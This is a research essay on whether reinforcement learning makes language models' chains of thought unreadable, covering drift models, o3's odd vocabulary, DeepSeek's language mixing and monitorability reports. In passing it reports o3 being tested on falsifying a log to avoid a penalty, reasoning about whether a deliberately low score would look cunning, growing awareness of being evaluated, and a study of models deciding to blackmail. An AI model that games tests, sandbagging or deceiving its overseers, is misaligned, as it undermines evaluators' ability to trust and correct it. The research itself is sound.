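Longer tasks also produce more text. If the number of tokens per update is fixed, a task eight times as long allows one-eighth as many rollouts. N_e|s| then falls as 1/H². The table shows an example with Δ = 1 percentage point, a 50% pass rate and 512 rollouts per update for the single-turn task.

| Turns | N_e\|s\| with 512 rollouts | N_e\|s\| with the same number of tokens | Same number of tokens, updates divided by length |
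| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| 8 | 13 | 1.6 | 13 |
| 64 | 1.6 | 0.025 | 1.6 |

The effect is much larger than that of rare rewards, and it doesn't slow drift. With 64 turns and 512 rollouts, N_e is only 800, so a rare style could become dominant by chance within a run of ordinary length. With the same number of tokens but eight rollouts, N_e would be about 12. Each update would then change the model so much that the toy model's small-step approximation would fail, and a developer would probably have to lower the learning rate to train at all.

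The original form of GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length, which offsets the first loss of 1/H. The step per turn becomes H times smaller, so N_e|s| returns to nΔ/(ησ). Only the loss from having fewer rollouts remains, as the last column shows. Selection also slows down, and with 512 rollouts and 64 turns, N_e rises to about 3.3 million. Dr. GRPO removes the division by length because that division biases training in other ways, so it should be more exposed to drift on long tasks if the learning rate stays the same.

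Turns in a real task aren't independent. Once a model has written nonsense, it reads that nonsense on later turns and may continue in the same style. In the toy model, this makes selection stronger and drift faster by the same factor, so N_e|s| doesn't change.

The assumption about total harm matters more. If each unreadable turn carries the same risk of ruining the task, total harm grows with the number of turns and the 1/H loss disappears. A garbled plan might be just as dangerous on turn 40 as in a one-turn problem. But an agent with many turns may have more chances to notice and correct a mistake, which would make each unreadable turn less harmful.

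Agents also tend to succeed less often on long tasks. If an agent must complete every turn correctly and has a 95% chance on each, it succeeds on 66% of eight-turn tasks but only 4% of 64-turn tasks. The effects of rare rewards then apply as well.

### Credit for individual turns

The loss from long tasks comes from giving every turn the same advantage. A more precise method would credit each turn only for how much it changed the chance of success. If running a test raised that chance from 40% to 45%, the turn would get a credit of 0.05, even if the agent later failed.

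These changes add up to the final result. When the estimates are exact, the changes are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to σ². Each turn then carries only its own share of the noise instead of the whole task's. In the toy model, this leaves the average push on an unreadable style unchanged but reduces the variance by a factor of H, so N_e|s| returns to nΔ/(ησ), its value for a single-turn task.

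In practice, estimates of how much each turn contributed are far from exact. One approach is to run several continuations from the same intermediate point and compare how often they succeed, which requires many more rollouts. Another is to train a second network, called a critic, to predict the final reward from the work so far. PPO uses a critic, while GRPO doesn't. Wang and colleagues found that PPO reached an average peak success rate of 67.6% across four tasks and GRPO reached 67.5%. If the critic gave much better credit to individual turns, it didn't noticeably raise the success rate.

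Better credit would also strengthen selection, both for and against unreadable reasoning. Turn-level credit protects readable text from being displaced by chance, but if unreadable reasoning slightly helped on some turns, turn-level credit would spread it more reliably.

### Reasoning collapse in multi-turn agents

Reinforcement learning can degrade the reasoning of agents on long tasks, though the known cases don't look like the gibberish in o3's reasoning. *RAGEN* (2025) trained agents on several simple games and found that performance on some of them improved early and then collapsed. In a game about choosing between two options with symbolic names, the agents at first discussed what the names might mean and which option would give more reward. Later, their responses became repetitive and nearly identical. *RAGEN* calls this an "Echo Trap" and suggests that training had strengthened shortcuts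 that happened to earn rewards. A critic could delay the instability but didn't stop the reasoning from getting worse.

This resembles the loss of variety that drift would cause, but selection, or feedback that favours the most common response, could also cause it. Only repeated runs from the same starting model could distinguish these causes.

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues continued this work and found a less obvious failure, which they call template collapse. The agents keep writing fluent and varied text, but it stops depending on the problem. An agent might produce several different-sounding plans for a puzzle that would fit any other puzzle equally well. To detect this, Wang and colleagues calculated how probable each piece of reasoning would be after every prompt in the batch, and checked whether it was most probable after its original prompt. With 64 prompts, reasoning that contained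 no information about its prompt would pass this check 1.6% of the time.

The match between reasoning and prompts declined well before task performance did. Generic reasoning must therefore have reduced the agents' reward only slightly at first, so selection against it was weak, as the drift hypothesis requires. However, the reasoning that spread was readable, and Wang and colleagues propose a systematic cause rather than random drift. They argue that when rewards vary little, the KL and entropy terms dominate the update and push the reasoning for every prompt in the same general direction.

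In a test of the role of reward variation, four agents each trained on a different quarter of the Sokoban prompts. The agent trained where rewards varied most solved 21.1% of the puzzles, and the next solved 19.5%. The two agents trained where rewards barely varied solved 10.7% and 11.0%. The score for how closely the reasoning matched its prompt fell steadily as reward variation decreased, from 0.95 to 0.73.

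Another experiment made the results of the agent's actions more random. Success rates fell and the reasoning became more generic. Randomness increases the variation in rewards without adding information about which reasoning was better, so the finding fits the idea that noise can overwhelm weak selection. It also fits the simpler explanation that a plan that depends on the details of a puzzle is less useful when the agent's moves often have unintended results.

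Neither study varied the number of turns alone, so neither tests the predicted 1/H loss. A direct test could divide the same task into 8 or 64 turns, keep the number of rollouts and the final reward the same, and measure how much reasoning style differs between random seeds. The toy model predicts more variation with 64 turns, unless the developer divides each update by length or credits individual turns.

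### Predictions and evidence

The table compares the toy model's predictions with the published results.

| Change in training | Prediction | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger groups, more rollouts per update | Less influence for chance, unless the learning rate rises as fast as the number of rollouts | Liu and colleagues improved accuracy with groups of 512, but also used eight times as many rollouts per update. In their simulation, larger samples stopped correct tokens from losing probability. |
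| Larger groups, same number of rollouts | Little change on problems of medium difficulty, apart from noise in the choice of prompts | Accuracy shows no consistent order in the experiments of Gong and colleagues or Wang and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues found that larger groups help in long runs. |
| Rare successes | Weaker selection under GRPO if nonsense ruins a fixed fraction of successes, but slow drift in small groups | Wang and colleagues found more generic reasoning where rewards varied little, and attribute it to the KL and entropy terms. |
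| Rare failures | Weaker selection only if nonsense multiplies existing errors | Bay and Yearick's simulation confirms that silent groups become common, but does not include reasoning style. |
| Dynamic sampling | Faster selection and faster drift per update, with the same balance between them | Bay and Yearick's simulation shows faster learning at 3.5 times the sampling cost. |
| Longer tasks with one final reward | Much more influence for chance if total harm stays the same and updates are not divided by length | *RAGEN* and *RAGEN-2* found repetitive or generic reasoning in agents, without isolating the number of turns. |
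| Credit for individual turns | Less influence for chance on long tasks | PPO's critic made almost no difference to average success rates in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. |

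## Does unreadable reasoning become more common late in training?

In the few training runs for which developers have reported changes over time, strange wording became more common. OpenAI's o3 used words such as "vantage" and "illusions" at ordinary rates at first and far more often later, and a small DeepSeek model increasingly mixed languages. But neither result measures the share of reasoning that a person can't follow. The best-known examples from o3, in which it repeats odd words in a loop, also seem to come mainly from a later stage of training that works differently.

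In some runs, the outputs suddenly turn to gibberish and the reward falls, often because of a numerical fault in the training software. The drift hypothesis instead concerns gradual changes in wording, which can continue for thousands of updates while the reward keeps rising.

### Language mixing in DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of worked reasoning. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for using the required tags. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response.

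R1-Zero's training run lasted 10,400 updates, each with 16 rollouts on each of 32 questions. It included a small KL penalty, but DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 updates. The penalty could therefore slow changes in the model's writing, but it didn't keep pulling the writing back toward the starting model's style.

DeepSeek tracked ten words that suggest R1-Zero is checking its work, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify". Their total count rose gradually, to between five and seven times its starting level. But R1-Zero hardly used "wait" early on, used it occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and used it in large bursts after update 8,000. A gradual rise in the total can therefore hide sudden increases in individual words.

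These words are readable and probably useful, so their rise is weak evidence about gibberish. The counts are also hard to interpret because R1-Zero's responses became much longer during the run, and longer responses contain more of most words. At about update 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and the average length jumped. The added length may explain part of the late increase in "wait".

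The clearest evidence of how language mixing changes during training comes from a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it with and without an extra reward for language consistency, which is the proportion of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. Consistency gradually declined during training without the extra reward but stayed stable with it.

Language consistency is a poor measure of readability, though. The o3 fragment "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" would get a perfect score because every word is English, while a clear sentence with one Chinese term would score lower. The rate of language mixing also depends on the prompts. When DeepSeek trained the later R1 model, mixing was especially common if the prompts involved several languages, so a change in the training data could change the rate even if the model responded to each prompt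 as before.

In Meta's *CWM*, gibberish usually declined at first but could increase later. If other runs follow this pattern, measurements from the first part of a run could be misleading about the rest.

### Odd words in OpenAI's o3

The most detailed account of changing vocabulary is OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI. They compared checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from part of o3's capabilities training, the stage of reinforcement learning that makes a model better at tasks. For o3, this stage came before any safety training. They gave each checkpoint five alignment tests, including one in which the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty.

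Early checkpoints rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later checkpoints used them more often, and increasingly to refer to something outside the scenario. For example, "scoreboard" might at first mean part of the task, but later it was more likely to mean whatever was grading the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to notice these words, because sentences that contain them can look normal. A reader who knew only the ordinary meanings might misunderstand the reasoning.

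In the same run, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This figure measures the subject of the reasoning rather than its readability, and a grader can only detect such statements where the text is clear enough to understand.

Schoen described the stranger words in an August 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*. Words such as "vantage", "disclaim" and "illusions" started at about the rates found in web text from 2017, before language models wrote much of the web, and became enormously more common over capabilities training. They were even more common, per token of reasoning, on the graduate-level science questions of the GPQA benchmark than on alignment tests, so they can't just be a reaction to odd scenarios about deception. The most common word also varied by type of task, with "illusions"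 common in some and "marinade" in others.

A word can become much more common during training and still be fairly rare. If it starts at one in a million tokens and becomes a thousand times as common, it appears once in every thousand tokens. Its effect on a reader depends on whether it replaces something important. Schoen informally estimates that the odd words make sense about a third of the time.

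A reasoning sample posted in the LessWrong discussion of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* contains the phrase "But overshadow parted illusions: The typical model (ChatGPT) is high performance". In the surrounding text, the model considers whether a deliberately low test score would look cunning or merely incompetent. A reader can ignore "overshadow parted illusions" and still follow the argument. But the contributor who posted the sample warns that such reasoning often fits several incompatible explanations of why the model acted as it did.

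### Where o3's loops came from

The repeated words may have appeared later in training than the odd vocabulary. In a comment under *The unintelligibility is ours*, a commenter, evidently Schoen, reports that o3's reasoning after capabilities training had new words and shifted meanings, but not the extreme repetition seen in the released model. The commenter attributes the repetition almost entirely to the safety training that followed.

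During that later stage, OpenAI trained o3 directly on examples of reasoning, so the training acted on the wording, whereas RLVR rewards only the result. The earlier calculations about group size and effective population size don't apply to training on fixed examples. If Schoen is right about the timing, the loops in the released o3 are poor evidence for drift during RLVR, even though they appeared late in training overall. The gradual change in vocabulary during capabilities training is more relevant.

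Another participant in the discussion doubts that o3 shows what reinforcement learning normally does. They argue that models from many other developers write more ordinary English, including some that probably had more reinforcement learning than o3. Schoen replies that those developers may have trained their models' reasoning to be readable, at least indirectly. Both could be right, and outsiders usually can't check because developers disclose little about what they do to the reasoning at each stage.

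The same uncertainty affects comparisons between successive models. In Apollo Research's tests, as quoted in the discussion, non-Latin characters made up 0.016% of GPT-5's reasoning tokens, 0.012% of a version of GPT-5.2's and 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's. The jump is large, but the models differ in more than the length of their training. A new model may also pick up odd words by learning from an older model's reasoning. If so, finding those words in both models isn't independent evidence that models tend to develop them.

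### How the choice of words can exaggerate a rise

Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for odd words by comparing how often words appear in the reasoning and in general web text, then picking out extreme outliers. This works well for finding unusual vocabulary, but it can mislead researchers about how word use changes during training. If they choose the words most overused at the end of training and trace them back to the start, nearly all will show a rise.

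For example, suppose that 1,000 odd words start out equally common, and that each one's frequency doubles or halves at random ten times during training. About one word will double every time and end up 1,024 times as common. About ten others will end up 256 times as common. Someone who studied only those eleven words would see a large, consistent rise, even though about as many of the 1,000 words became rarer as became more common.

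Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing the words at an early checkpoint, or by tracking all unusual words together. In this example, the combined frequency would still rise about ninefold, because a word's frequency can rise much more than it can fall. That increase is far smaller than the one in the selected words, and a few words would account for most of it. It would also help to know how many odd words became common for a while and then disappeared.

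Selection of this kind probably doesn't explain the whole change in o3. Schoen reads the reasoning in bulk and describes a general shift in how the model writes. But without a measure that covers all the text, it is hard to say how much of the reasoning became less readable.

### When a run collapses

In *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the reward for one system, mSearch-R1, fell sharply starting at about update 160. Its responses also grew uncontrollably, a common symptom of reasoning loops. A second system, trained with a different reward, kept improving. Update 160 is very early compared with R1-Zero's 10,400 updates, so a collapse doesn't have to come late.

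The experiment doesn't establish why mSearch-R1 collapsed, but a mismatch between two programs often causes such failures. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers usually generate rollouts with a fast sampling program and calculate the updates with a separate training program. Both programs load the same model parameters but do the arithmetic differently, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token.

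The order of additions alone can cause a difference. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, 257 is rounded to 256. If a computer starts with 256 and adds 1 twice, it gets 256. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 258. Software often keeps intermediate sums in a more precise format, which makes the errors smaller, but a model performs a huge number of such operations for each token. Its next token also depends on everything it has already written. One explanation in *FP8-RL* (2026) is that BF16 rounding errors build up as a response gets longer.

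Most of these errors are harmless. In *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the average difference in token probability was small in each batch, but the largest could reach 1.0, which means one program gave a token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0.

*LongCat-Next* (2026) traced many collapses to one or a few tokens of this kind. The sampling program might give a token a probability above 40% while the training program gave it about 1%. For the other tokens in the same response, the two programs' probabilities differed by about 0.1 percentage points on average.

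One token can do so much damage because GRPO treats the rollouts as samples from the model it is training. In this example, the token appears about 40 times as often as the training program's calculation implies. If the rollout succeeds, the update raises the probability of a token that should hardly ever have appeared, and if it fails, the update lowers a probability that is already very low.

Normally, these downward pushes stop by themselves, because the algorithm rarely penalizes a token that the model rarely writes. With a mismatch, the sampling program may keep producing the token, so the pushes continue. They also change parameters that the model uses for other tokens. Multiplying the token's contribution by 0.01/0.4, or 1/40, could correct for its excess appearances, but such corrections don't always work.

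In the LongCat-Next runs, the number of responses with a severe mismatch rose along with the randomness of the outputs and the size of the gradients. The disagreement between the two programs also grew, and the reward eventually fell. These changes could reinforce one another, because a larger update may make the two programs disagree more, which makes the next update less reliable.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) adds that the mismatch changes during training. Long runs can still collapse even with existing corrections. If a run produces gibberish only after thousands of updates, the cause may therefore be a numerical fault that got worse rather than a strange style that slowly spread.

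To tell the two apart, researchers could record the largest probability gap between the programs alongside the reward and a readability score. If readability falls while the reward rises and the gap stays small, numerical collapse is an unlikely explanation. In a possible intermediate case, a mismatch too small to ruin a run might still put unlikely tokens into some successful rollouts, which would give training a steady supply of odd words to strengthen.

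### Monitorability is not readability

Recent reports that models are becoming harder to monitor don't settle whether their reasoning is becoming less readable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, comes closest to the subject because it covers the effects of initial training on text, model architecture, reinforcement learning and data written by other models, but it measures two properties other than readability.

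The first is how well a model can solve tasks without writing out its reasoning. Some changes in architecture improved this ability, and it was also better in models that predicted text better before reinforcement learning. If a model can do more work without writing it down, a monitor has less to read, even if the text that remains is perfect English.

The second property is how well a model can control its written reasoning, for instance when asked to reason in a particular way. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase this control. A model with good control might be able to hide something from a monitor, but it might also be able to write more clearly on request.

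A model's reasoning can be both poorly controlled and hard to read. Schoen describes a model that wrote that it needed to get "marinade" out of its brain, apparently while trying to stop repeating the word. Such repetition would make the text harder to read, but by OpenAI's measure the lack of control would be a good sign for monitoring, because the model would also struggle to disguise its reasoning.

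Findings on how training affects control are also mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that control increased somewhat with model size but fell quickly with more post-training, the training that follows the initial learning from text. The November result that reinforcement learning can increase control may differ because the models or kinds of training were different. OpenAI calls both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

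The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from pre-release tests of frontier models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. They define monitorability as whether a monitor can catch a model doing something undesirable, which depends on the model's actions as well as its reasoning. Tests of successive models also can't show when a change occurred within a training run.

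### What the time courses leave out

The available time courses use different measures, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

| Model | Measure | Points compared | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | Count of ten reflective words | Throughout 10,400 updates | Gradual rise, to 5–7 times the starting level |
| R1-Zero | Use of "wait" | Throughout 10,400 updates | Almost none at first, with large bursts after update 8,000 |
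| DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, without the language reward | Share of words in the target language | Throughout training | Gradual decline |
| o3 during capabilities training | "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" | A series of checkpoints | More frequent, with a change in meaning |
| o3 during capabilities training | "Vantage", "disclaim", "illusions" and similar words | Start of training and later | From about web-text rates to far higher ones |
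| mSearch-R1 | Reward and response length | Throughout training | Sudden collapse from about update 160 |

Only the last row describes an abrupt failure. None of the rows shows whether unreadable reasoning levels off. Showing that would require measuring readability at several points late in a run.

Sullivan and Koller developed a test that could supply such a measure. They cut a model's reasoning off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through, and asked three other small models to guess its final answer each time. The other models saw the partial reasoning but not the original question. If they could guess the answer, the reasoning was probably legible, at least to a language model.

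Sullivan and Koller also repeated each run with five random seeds, using three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. However, they chose checkpoints by accuracy and didn't measure legibility throughout training. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was less legible after RLVR than after training on worked examples, but the researchers tested only the most accurate checkpoint from each of these models' RLVR runs.

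Sullivan and Koller tested two checkpoints from each RLVR run of the third model, Qwen. One was the most accurate, with an average of 79%. The other was the checkpoint closest in accuracy to a Qwen model trained on worked examples, which averaged 63%. The less accurate checkpoints scored 0.01 higher on legibility than that model, and the most accurate ones scored 0.02 higher. Qwen's reasoning therefore stayed about equally legible as its accuracy rose. But most of the improvement came from learning to stop after its first answer, so they didn't expect much language drift in this case.

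A better study would apply the same test and questions to checkpoints at regular intervals and have people read a sample of the reasoning. It would need several seeds for every setting, including runs in which odd wording appeared and then faded. It should also record when each stage of training begins, because measuring only the finished model would combine the effects of outcome rewards with those of any later training on example reasoning. None of the runs described here varied the batch size or the number of turns while tracking readability, so they can't show whether the rise depends on either one, as the toy model predicts.

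## Does unreadable reasoning hurt, help or make no difference to reward?

The drift hypothesis only works if unreadable reasoning has almost no effect on success. If it clearly helped, selection alone would spread it, and if it clearly did harm, selection should remove it. In the toy model, with a step size of 0.1 and 512 rollouts per update, chance dominates in the long run only if the success rates of readable and unreadable rollouts differ by less than about 0.01 percentage points.

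Training responds to how often unreadable rollouts succeed compared with readable rollouts on the same problem, whether or not the unreadable text causes the difference. If a model tends to write nonsense when it is already stuck, GRPO will make nonsense less likely even if it is harmless. Similarly, a useless phrase can spread if it tends to follow good reasoning. Knowing whether a phrase helps the model is therefore not enough to predict whether training will make it more common.

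### Jose's study of 14 models

Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* is the best-known attempt to measure the effect. Jose collected reasoning from 14 models and had GPT-4o score its illegibility. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30, QwQ 3.78, and smaller models trained on R1's outputs about 3.3. The Claude models' reasoning stayed readable, but the other models' reasoning tended to get less legible as the questions got harder.

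To test whether the illegible text mattered, Jose then had models answer using only the legible parts of their reasoning, and accuracy fell by 53%. In a separate test, Jose sampled 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and checked whether the more legible attempts were more often correct. Legibility and accuracy had very little correlation overall, although they were correlated on many individual questions, positively on some and negatively on others.

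At face value, the removal test suggests that models depend heavily on unreadable text, while the resampling test suggests that they do about as well without it. Both could be true, because the tests make different comparisons, but some of the study's data was unreliable.

### The rerun with another host

Jose ran R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host open models. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, suspected that Targon, the company that hosted R1 for Jose's results, had set the model up incorrectly. In nostalgebraist's experience, R1 usually reasons in fluent English, but a badly configured copy sometimes produces "token soup", which looks almost like words picked at random from the whole vocabulary. One of Jose's examples contains "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern". Token soup can also appear in the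 final answer, so it isn't specific to reasoning.

To check, nostalgebraist reran the R1 experiment with Jose's code and a different host, Novita. R1 answered the first 100 science questions of GPQA Diamond three times each, without the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4o again scored the reasoning.

| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (rerun) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
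| Scored 5 or higher | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Scored 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No response in the rerun scored above 5. Jose's paper reported that 29.4% of responses scored 7 or higher, but nostalgebraist counted 20.3% in the published data and couldn't explain the discrepancy.

The accuracy results suggest that the fault lay with Targon. The small rise in fully correct answers could be luck, but wrong answers fell by more than 11 points. On the questions where Jose's three responses had averaged 7 or higher for illegibility, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Both hosts apparently stored the model's parameters in the same compressed 8-bit format, so compression alone doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek no longer offers R1, so a direct comparison with its own copy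 isn't possible.

Jose replied that the rerun was convincing and that the paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. Jose added that testing each host's accuracy first would have been better than relying on OpenRouter's labels. Jose still finds the removal and resampling results interesting and thinks, though not confidently, that the results for Qwen's models (which include QwQ) depend less on the host.

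If a hosting company's software produced R1's gibberish, the gibberish is not evidence of what reinforcement learning selected, because the faulty copy was writing text that the original model would almost never have written. Such a fault also occurs after training, so it could not have put odd tokens into rewarded rollouts the way a fault in the sampling program during training could.

The rerun covered only R1, so it doesn't cast doubt on DeepSeek's report that R1-Zero mixed languages, or on Schoen and Nitishinskaya's finding of odd vocabulary in o3. But reports of gibberish in open models now need more checking. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, another LessWrong post, describes difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and inconsistent scores from different language-model judges. It suggests that the judges may sometimes have marked reasoning down for containing Chinese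 words that made sense in context.

"Illegible" can mean several things. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) separates legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) from coverage (whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). A page of dense algebra could have poor legibility but full coverage, while a jumble of tokens would probably do badly on both.

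### Why deleting the text doesn't show what it was worth

Even with a correctly hosted model, the 53% fall wouldn't show that training favours unreadable text. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems whether it writes a certain passage readably or unreadably, but 30% when someone deletes the passage. Deletion halves the success rate even though the unreadable version has no advantage. Training compares the rollouts that the model actually produces, and a model that doesn't write unreadable text in one place normally writes something else there instead of leaving a gap.

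In discussing the rerun, Jose pointed out that illegible reasoning might help a model compared with no reasoning but still be worse than the legible reasoning it could have written. nostalgebraist agreed that these are different comparisons, and said the claim that Targon's gibberish wasn't helping meant only that legible reasoning would have done better. nostalgebraist also suspects that the gibberish was no better than stopping early, but hasn't tested this.

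Sullivan and Koller go further than the removal test allows. In October 2026, six months after the rerun, they still cited it as evidence that the text is useful to the model and "therefore legible to" it. The fall in accuracy has several other possible causes:

- The illegible parts may have contained useful steps. If a garbled paragraph includes the line "so x = 7", deleting the paragraph also deletes the 7. Schoen notes that, in Jose's study, paraphrasing the illegible sections sometimes restored performance, which suggests that some of them had recoverable content.
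- The shortened text may confuse the model. It never learned to continue from reasoning with pieces missing, so it may do badly for that reason alone.
- The model may simply have less to work with. To rule this out, a researcher could delete the same amount of readable text from similar places and see how far accuracy falls.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes an experiment in which QwQ was given complete chains of thought and answered from each one several times. QwQ answered correctly more often from the more illegible chains, but the effect disappeared after accounting for their length.

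Editing a model's reasoning can also make parts of it look less important than they are. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied models deciding whether to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. When they removed a sentence from the reasoning, the model often expressed the same idea later. This made statements of a plan hard to remove, but removing them completely had a large effect on the decision. Someone who deleted such a sentence once and saw no change would wrongly conclude that it didn't matter.

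Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage the blackmail. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the model's immediate plan 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model itself had produced at that point in its reasoning. The researchers therefore recommend generating alternatives with the model instead of editing its text by hand.

### Comparing continuations from the same point

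To follow this advice, a researcher would stop a model partway through its reasoning and let it continue many times from the same point. The researcher would then compare how often the model succeeds when the continuation begins with unreadable text and when it begins with readable text. This works much like a randomized trial, because the problem and the earlier reasoning are identical and random sampling decides which continuation the model writes. The researcher should label each continuation by its first few words only, because later nonsense may be the result of an earlier mistake in the continuation.

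Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used a similar method on ordinary readable reasoning. They ran 50 continuations from each step of a solution to estimate how much the step changed the probability of the model's final answer. In one geometry solution, two sentences in which the model wondered whether it had made an error looked equally important, but one left the probability of the correct answer unchanged and the other raised it from about 52% to 94%.

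Only about 2% of the steps written by a small Qwen model changed the probability by more than 10 points. Language models that read the solutions were bad at identifying these steps, especially when the final answer was correct. If capable models can't reliably identify which readable sentences matter, a person's impression that the phrase "vantage illusions" does nothing is weak evidence too.

This method would need far more continuations to measure the effect of unreadable text. With 50 continuations and a success rate near 50%, each estimate has a standard error of about 7 points, but the drift hypothesis depends on differences well below one point. A study could combine results from thousands of branching points, since the average effect matters more than the effect of any one phrase.

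It would also need to follow the effect through the whole rollout. Macar and colleagues found that a misleading hint affected a model's reasoning through many small nudges rather than one decisive sentence. A habit of writing odd words might similarly hurt reward very little each time, but the harm could add up over a long chain of thought.

Jose's resampling test is the closest to what happens in training, because it compares whole attempts at the same question. But it was too small to show that legibility has no effect on reward. If half of the 10,000 attempts were legible and half were not, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 2.8 percentage points or more. The rises and falls on individual questions are hard to interpret for the same reason. With 50 legible and 50 illegible attempts at a question that the model gets right half the time, chance alone typically produces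 a gap of about 10 points in either direction.

### What Meta saw during training

*CWM* provides the most direct evidence on whether unreadable reasoning raises or lowers reward. It reports an early decline in gibberish and attributes this to lower rewards, but doesn't give the size of the disadvantage.

The later increase was most noticeable on software engineering tasks, where the agent could take up to 128 turns before it received a reward. This fits the toy model's prediction that selection weakens on long tasks. But these tasks also gave partial credit. A patch that failed the tests earned 0 instead of −1 if it was similar enough to the correct one, so a rollout with gibberish could score higher than the rest of its group without solving the problem.

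Meta's gibberish also differs from o3's vocabulary. It was typically a run of tokens to which the model assigned very low probability, as if a few bad samples had derailed the reasoning. o3, by contrast, was habitually using words such as "illusions" by the end of training. Such gibberish could easily lower reward even if o3's habitual words make almost no difference to it, so a result for one may not apply to the other.

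### Does o3's strange text do any work?

nostalgebraist and Schoen have argued about this at length on LessWrong, but they disagree less than it first appears. Both think that the long loops of repeated words probably do nothing. Schoen considers this almost certain, but considers it certainly false that every use of the odd words is useless. A phrase such as "watchers might check" seems to carry information about who could be grading the model, and deleting it could change what the model does next. Schoen thinks there are many borderline cases between the two.

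nostalgebraist sees the odd text as an accident of a poorly constrained training process. One reason is that o3 doesn't seem to understand it. When nostalgebraist asked the model to work out the meaning of a string of its own favourite words, it counted letters, tried simple ciphers and looked for hidden messages. It then fell into a loop of the same words, repeating one phrase 14 times, without noticing the connection. Schoen replies that a model may be unable to explain a word in its input and still make use of it while reasoning. This seems right, since people can also use a word correctly without being able to define it, but it doesn't show that o3 actually uses these words.

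nostalgebraist's other reason is that some models from other developers outperform o3 while writing more ordinary English, so high performance doesn't seem to require o3's style. But nostalgebraist accepts that removing the odd words from o3 would probably damage its reasoning, because the model has adapted to them. A habit can be unnecessary in general and still be hard for a particular model to drop.

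The third participant, 1a3orn, thinks the repetition is a weakness that better training would remove, making the reasoning clearer and more effective. If so, selection should act against the repetition, and its survival in o3 would need an explanation. Schoen's evidence that the loops came mostly from safety training may provide one, since at that stage they could become common without increasing reward.

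### Were readable models trained to be readable?

Schoen doubts that models with readable reasoning show what happens when developers leave the reasoning alone. According to the discussion, Anthropic directly rewarded or penalized its models' reasoning until Claude 4.5. It did not intend to do so with later models, but it first trained them on reasoning written by earlier Claude models, and some training episodes accidentally exposed their reasoning to the grader. Schoen concludes that Anthropic has, in effect, trained every Claude model's chain of thought.

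nostalgebraist interprets the same history differently. The newer Claude models stayed readable after Anthropic stopped deliberately training their reasoning, so a readable starting point may be enough. nostalgebraist also objects that Schoen's view is hard to test. If an unreadable model counts as evidence for the view, and a readable one only suggests that its developer secretly intervened, then no model could count against it.

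This objection is fair, but readable models don't rule out weak selection either. If style has almost no effect on reward and drift is slow, a model that starts out readable should usually stay readable throughout an ordinary training run. The toy model likewise predicts that a model that starts out strange should usually stay strange. A developer could get better evidence by training two copies of one model identically, after first training one on readable examples and the other on odd ones. If the odd copy became more readable, with no pressure on its reasoning, selection would be favouring readable text.

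Comparing different models can't show whether unreadable reasoning hurts, helps or makes no difference to reward. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* ranked 12 models by how well weaker models could use their reasoning, and the highest-performing models came last. This doesn't mean that unreadable reasoning made them stronger, because strong models may skip steps that weaker ones need, or their developers may have trained them longer.

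### A theorem that seems to favour unreadable text

Sullivan and Koller prove that for every limit on language drift, a looser limit lets a model earn a higher expected reward. Whether this shows that selection favours strange reasoning depends on what they count as drift.

They measure drift by how far a model's probabilities are from those of human writers, for the reasoning and the final answer together. Suppose people get a problem right 60% of the time, and a model writes exactly the same reasoning but gives the right answer 99% of the time. Its drift is about 1.2 on their scale. At 99.99% accuracy it is about 3.0, and it grows without limit as the model approaches perfect accuracy, even though the reasoning stays the same.

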